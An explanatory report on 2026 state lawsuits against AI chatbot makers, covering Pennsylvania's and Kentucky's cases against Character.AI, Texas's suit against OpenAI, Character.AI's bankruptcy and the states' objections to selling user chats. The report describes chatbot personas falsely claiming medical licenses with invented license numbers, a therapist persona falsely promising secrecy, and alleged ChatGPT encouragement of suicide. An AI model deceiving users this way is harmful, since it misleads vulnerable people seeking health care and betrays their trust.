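On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies in state court on similar facts but under a different law, for practicing medicine without a license. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026) reported that the suit was the state's first against a chatbot's owner over medical content, and noted that Kentucky had recently sued the company over harm to minors.

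The evidence came from a state investigator who opened an account and searched for "psychiatry." According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), he chose "Emilie," a persona described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." When he told it that he felt sad, empty and tired, it mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. He asked whether it could assess him for medication, and it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor." It then claimed to have a medical degree from Imperial College London and a Pennsylvania license, and gave an invalid license number. The persona had about 45,500 interactions by mid-April.

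Pennsylvania's legal theory avoids some of the difficulties in Paxton's. The state's Medical Practice Act forbids anyone without a license to "hold forth as authorized to practice medicine," and the state does not have to show that anyone was injured, so it has less need to prove what users believed after reading a disclaimer. A National Law Review article concluded that disclaimers "may not be enough" if the court accepts the theory. But the state must still persuade the court that a company holds itself out as a doctor when one of its characters does so. Pennsylvania also asked only for an order to stop the conduct, whereas Texas could seek penalties under the DTPA.

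The Pennsylvania case had no known ruling by early December 2026, and no court is known to have decided whether a chatbot's false claim to be licensed makes its operator liable for deception.

Chatbots from companies other than the two Paxton named also made false claims of this kind. In June 2026, a reporter for the news outlet Spotlight PA described symptoms to doctor personas on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI and asked for a diagnosis. Chatbots on all five services gave false Pennsylvania license numbers when prompted, according to *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026).

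Some states have passed laws specifically against the practice. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, listed Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Texas was not among them, so Paxton had to rely on general laws against deception.

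## September 2025 to December 2026: lawsuits against other companies and Character.AI's bankruptcy

By early December 2026, there was no public record of a lawsuit or settlement between Texas and Character.AI, or between Texas and Meta over AI Studio. There was also no record that Paxton had closed either investigation, though he could have done so without announcing it. During 2026 he sued other technology companies, while Character.AI went bankrupt and put its business up for sale.

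### Suits against Snap, Discord and Meta

Texas sued Snap, the company behind Snapchat, in February 2026 over alleged harms to minors. Snap moved the case from state to federal court, which may delay it. Law360 reported that Snap argued Texas was challenging conduct tied to the company's work with federal agencies on health and safety messages for teenagers.

On May 22, Paxton sued Discord in a state court in Collin County, north of Dallas. He accused the messaging platform of exposing children to predators and deceiving users about its safety, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Nevada, Indiana and New Jersey had also recently sued the company. Discord was one of the four services Paxton named when he opened the children's privacy investigation in December 2024, and he later expanded his investigation of it. Of the 2026 suits, this one is the most likely to have come out of that investigation.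 However, the accusations the Tribune reported do not concern the parental tools and data-sharing limits that Paxton cited in 2024.

Texas also sued Meta and WhatsApp in May. Instagram and WhatsApp were among the investigation's 15 targets in 2024, but the suit did not necessarily grow out of it. The suit is not known to concern AI Studio.

*Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reported that Paxton had sued or settled with Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and the gaming platform Roblox over the previous year. He used the state's consumer protection laws and alleged that the companies had too few safeguards, especially for children. An advantage of using the DTPA in such cases is that the long court fight over the SCOPE Act does not affect it.

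### The suit against OpenAI

On October 23, 2026, Paxton sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, also in Collin County. The suit is Texas's first known court test, against a chatbot maker, of claims like those it was investigating at Character.AI. Kite (2026) reported in *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* that Paxton sued under consumer protection laws, alleging that OpenAI used deceptive safety marketing and failed to protect young users.

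In a press release that Klibanoff quoted, Paxton's office alleged that ChatGPT has aided mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, humiliated professionals and weakened users' critical thinking. The office also called ChatGPT a tool that "fakes human compassion to collect their data with no parental oversight," where "their" refers to minors. That phrase combines the main concerns of the two earlier investigations.

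Texas would struggle to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular shooting or suicide, let alone a general loss of critical thinking. A deception claim may not require that proof. Texas could instead try to show that OpenAI told the public its product was safe while knowing of serious dangers. The company's internal records would then matter more than any single conversation.

Section 230 also gives OpenAI a weaker defense against Texas than it would give Character.AI or Meta's AI Studio. Most people who use ChatGPT talk to OpenAI's own assistant, not to a character that another user has named and described, so it is harder for OpenAI to argue that a user wrote the offending words.

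Paxton asked for an unusually broad injunction that would require OpenAI to block minors from ChatGPT and to get a court-appointed evaluator's approval for any new model. The first demand goes further than the SCOPE Act, which lets minors use the services it covers, and OpenAI would have to work out which of its users are minors. The second is even harder to fit into a consumer protection case. A court can order a company to stop deceiving people, but it is much less clear that it can decide which models the company may release.

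OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Tribune's request for comment. If the case reaches a ruling, the court may have to decide whether the DTPA covers people who use a chatbot without paying, a question that would also arise in a suit against Character.AI or Meta. A ruling would help less in deciding who is responsible when one user creates a therapist persona and another user talks to it.

### Criticism of Paxton's timing and choice of targets

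Paxton was running for the US Senate throughout these cases. He sued Discord four days before a Republican runoff against the incumbent, John Cornyn, and OpenAI 11 days before the general election. The Tribune described both suits as part of a "flurry" of litigation against businesses.

The choice of OpenAI also drew attention because Elon Musk, whose chatbot Grok competes with ChatGPT, was helping to fund Paxton's campaign. Users had made pornographic "deepfakes" with Grok from photographs, including photographs of children. Klibanoff reported that Texas had taken no action against Musk, while California's attorney general had opened an investigation. Illinois and a bipartisan group of other states had also demanded that Musk's company xAI stop Grok from producing such images, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI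 Bankruptcy* (2026). Klibanoff's report includes no response from Paxton's office to the comparison with Grok.

The dates and donations establish a conflict of interest, but not a motive. Paxton had sued TikTok and begun investigating Character.AI by the end of 2024, and other states brought similar suits against Discord and Roblox without any connection to his campaign. The lack of a public investigation of Grok is harder to explain, because sexual images of children are at least as serious as most of the harms Paxton alleged against other companies. Texas could be investigating Grok in private, but Paxton publicized his investigations of Character.AI and Meta.

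Paxton had been investigating Character.AI for 22 months when he sued OpenAI first. He may have done so because Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy 11 days earlier, and a state can expect to collect little from a bankrupt company. That does not explain why Texas had not sued Character.AI before the bankruptcy, as another state had.

### Kentucky's suit against Character.AI

On January 8, 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue Character.AI. Its attorney general, Russell Coleman, filed the case in Franklin Circuit Court against Character Technologies and its two founders. He alleged that the service exposed children to sexual content, encouraged self-harm and promoted drugs and alcohol, and that the company deceptively marketed it as safe for minors, according to Mountain Top Media's *Kentucky sues AI chatbot maker*.

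Coleman alleged both unfair and deceptive practices under Kentucky's consumer protection law and violations of its data protection law in a single case. Paxton had used these two kinds of law in separate investigations. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, Coleman claimed that Character.AI had no meaningful age checks or effective chat filters, and that it induced users to reveal their "most private thoughts and emotions." Legal Reader reported that Kentucky is seeking at least $2,000 for each violation.

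Some of Kentucky's evidence comes from the company's own records, which show more than 21.6 million US accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The states' figure of 2.1 million covers accounts "registered to minors," according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. If that wording is exact, the figure comes from registered ages, and any of those users in Texas were known minors under the SCOPE Act. Texas may have obtained similar records through its own demands.

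Character.AI said it was reviewing Kentucky's allegations. It also said it had gone "much further than the law requires" by ending open-ended chats for users under 18 in the United States.

### The under-18 limits and the bankruptcy

Character.AI ended those chats in November 2025, nearly a year after Paxton opened his first investigation and three months after his second. The company called the change one of several "extraordinary steps" and said it was more conservative than its competitors' measures. In 2026 it announced further measures, including closer monitoring of conversations and more help for users who mention suicide or self-harm.

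The limits addressed much of the danger that the families had described in their lawsuits, at least for teenagers who registered under their real ages. Texas could still seek penalties under the DTPA for earlier conduct. The limits were voluntary, and the Illinois Attorney General warned that a future owner could reverse them, so the states wanted them written into any sale.

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises how it deals with its debts. Bot Mutiny reported that the company blamed high costs and potential litigation. The company planned to sell or license substantially all its assets through a court-approved sale under Section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code.

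Character.AI auctioned a license to some of its intellectual property separately from its chatbot service and user data. Disney opened the bidding for the license at $20 million and won it at that price. In November, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC agreed to pay $10 million for the service and user data. After other bidders joined the auction, Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs the winner on December 2 with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

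Neither sale is final. Judge Brendan Shannon will hold a hearing on both sales on December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete them around December 31.

### The states' objections to selling users' conversations

Two days after the bankruptcy filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court in a notice that any sale would have to deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues." They reserved the right to object later. Several of the states had been investigating Character.AI since Megan Garcia sued in 2024, and the Illinois Attorney General said those states had found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law.

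The notice drew on the same kind of evidence as Paxton's August 2025 investigation. It quoted a therapist persona that had told a tester, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise." Jones (2026) opened *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* with this exchange to argue that the court should pause the sale. The sale included users' conversations, which the company had let its chatbots promise to keep secret.

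The states set nine conditions for a sale. The company's 48-page model contract for bidders left out all of them, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reported that under the agreement Smirks and Pangs signed on November 16, users' chats would move to the buyer without further consent and the promises about users' privacy would end once the sale closed.

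By late November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia had objected. They argued that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor requests to delete data. Giella reported that the data included, besides the chats, internet addresses and "risk scores" that the company had assigned to users it had flagged. At the states' urging, the court ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who assesses how a sale would affect users' data.

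Texas did not join either filing, and in November it was one of only nine states that stayed out. Its absence does not show a lack of interest, since Texas had filed separately in the bankruptcy of the genetic-testing company 23andMe. However, no separate Texas filing in the Character.AI case is publicly known.

The states won an important concession on December 2, when Character.AI announced that it would not transfer the accounts of users under 18 or any associated data. The company also denied that it was selling data to a "data buyer," saying that Smirks and Pangs would keep running the service and users would keep their chat histories.

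Even with the concession, the buyer would probably get the conversations of children who registered as adults, as B.R. presumably did. The buyer will also get the company's AI models. If the company trained those models on children's chats, as the Texas families alleged, excluding children's accounts from the sale will not remove what the models learned. As for adults, the company said the buyer was committed to "high safety and privacy standards," but the states wanted an obligation they could enforce.

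### What the sale could do to a Texas case

In *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character Technologies said it wanted to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances," as far as section 363 allows. A buyer on those terms gets the business without the seller's debts or most of its legal liabilities. That raises the price, which helps the seller's creditors. It can also prevent a state from penalizing the new owner for the seller's past conduct, even if the business looks unchanged.

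Texas had already faced this problem in a DTPA suit against General Motors. In August 2024, Paxton accused the carmaker of collecting data on people's driving since 2011 and passing it to others without properly telling the drivers. Today's GM bought the assets of the original General Motors in a Section 363 sale in 2009. In 2025, Texas added the old company's history to its suit, including its surveillance of consumer advocate Ralph Nader in the 1960s and deaths in fuel-tank fires. Texas wanted the jury to consider this history when deciding the penalty, because the DTPA lists previous violations and deterrence among the factors for setting it.

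GM asked the New York bankruptcy court that had approved the 2009 sale to intervene. On October 14, 2025, Chief Judge Martin Glenn, in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, told Texas to remove the old company's conduct from its suit. Texas had argued that it was punishing the new company only for its own violations and using the old company's conduct only to calculate the penalty. Glenn answered that basing even part of a penalty on the old company's conduct makes the new company pay for it. He also rejected the argument that the new company had inherited the old one's knowledge along with its books and records, because Texas had not pointed to specific people or documents. Texas could continue with claims based solely on the new company's own conduct.

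Texas appealed to a federal district court, arguing that the bankruptcy court should have stayed out of the dispute (Sullivan, 2026, *Texas Says NY Bankruptcy Court Erred By Ruling On GM Suit*). No decision on the appeal is publicly known.

Glenn's ruling does not bind Judge Shannon in Delaware, and much will depend on the wording of the sale order. But Glenn relied partly on a 2003 Trans World Airlines decision by the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, so a similar result is likely. Texas then could not penalize Smirks and Pangs for the false licenses that therapist personas claimed in 2025, or for the parental tools Character.AI lacked in 2024. It also could not cite either one to increase a penalty for something the new owner did later.

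If a persona claimed a license after the sale closed, Texas could sue the new owner over that claim. Glenn would not assume that a buyer knows what the seller knew, so it would help to send the owner a written warning after closing and before suing, as direct evidence of the owner's own knowledge.

Texas could also pursue Character Technologies for its past conduct. Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, but there is an exception for government regulatory actions, which Texas cited in the GM case. Texas could seek a judgment under that exception, but it would have to collect any penalty through the bankruptcy and share what remains with other creditors. The founders are not bankrupt, and Kentucky has sued them personally. The bankruptcy does not change Meta's position.

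A state can best protect its claims before the court approves a sale. Texas objected to the GM sale in 2009 and withdrew its objection after reaching an agreement with the company. In the Character.AI case, the general deadline for objections was November 18. After the auction, the court's procedures allowed only narrower objections, such as those about how the auction was run or who won it. Texas may therefore have to rely on whatever protections the other states obtain.

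Paxton ran for the Senate instead of seeking another term as attorney general, so he leaves office in January 2027. If the sale closes on schedule, his successor will take over the investigation of Character.AI just after the service gets a new owner.
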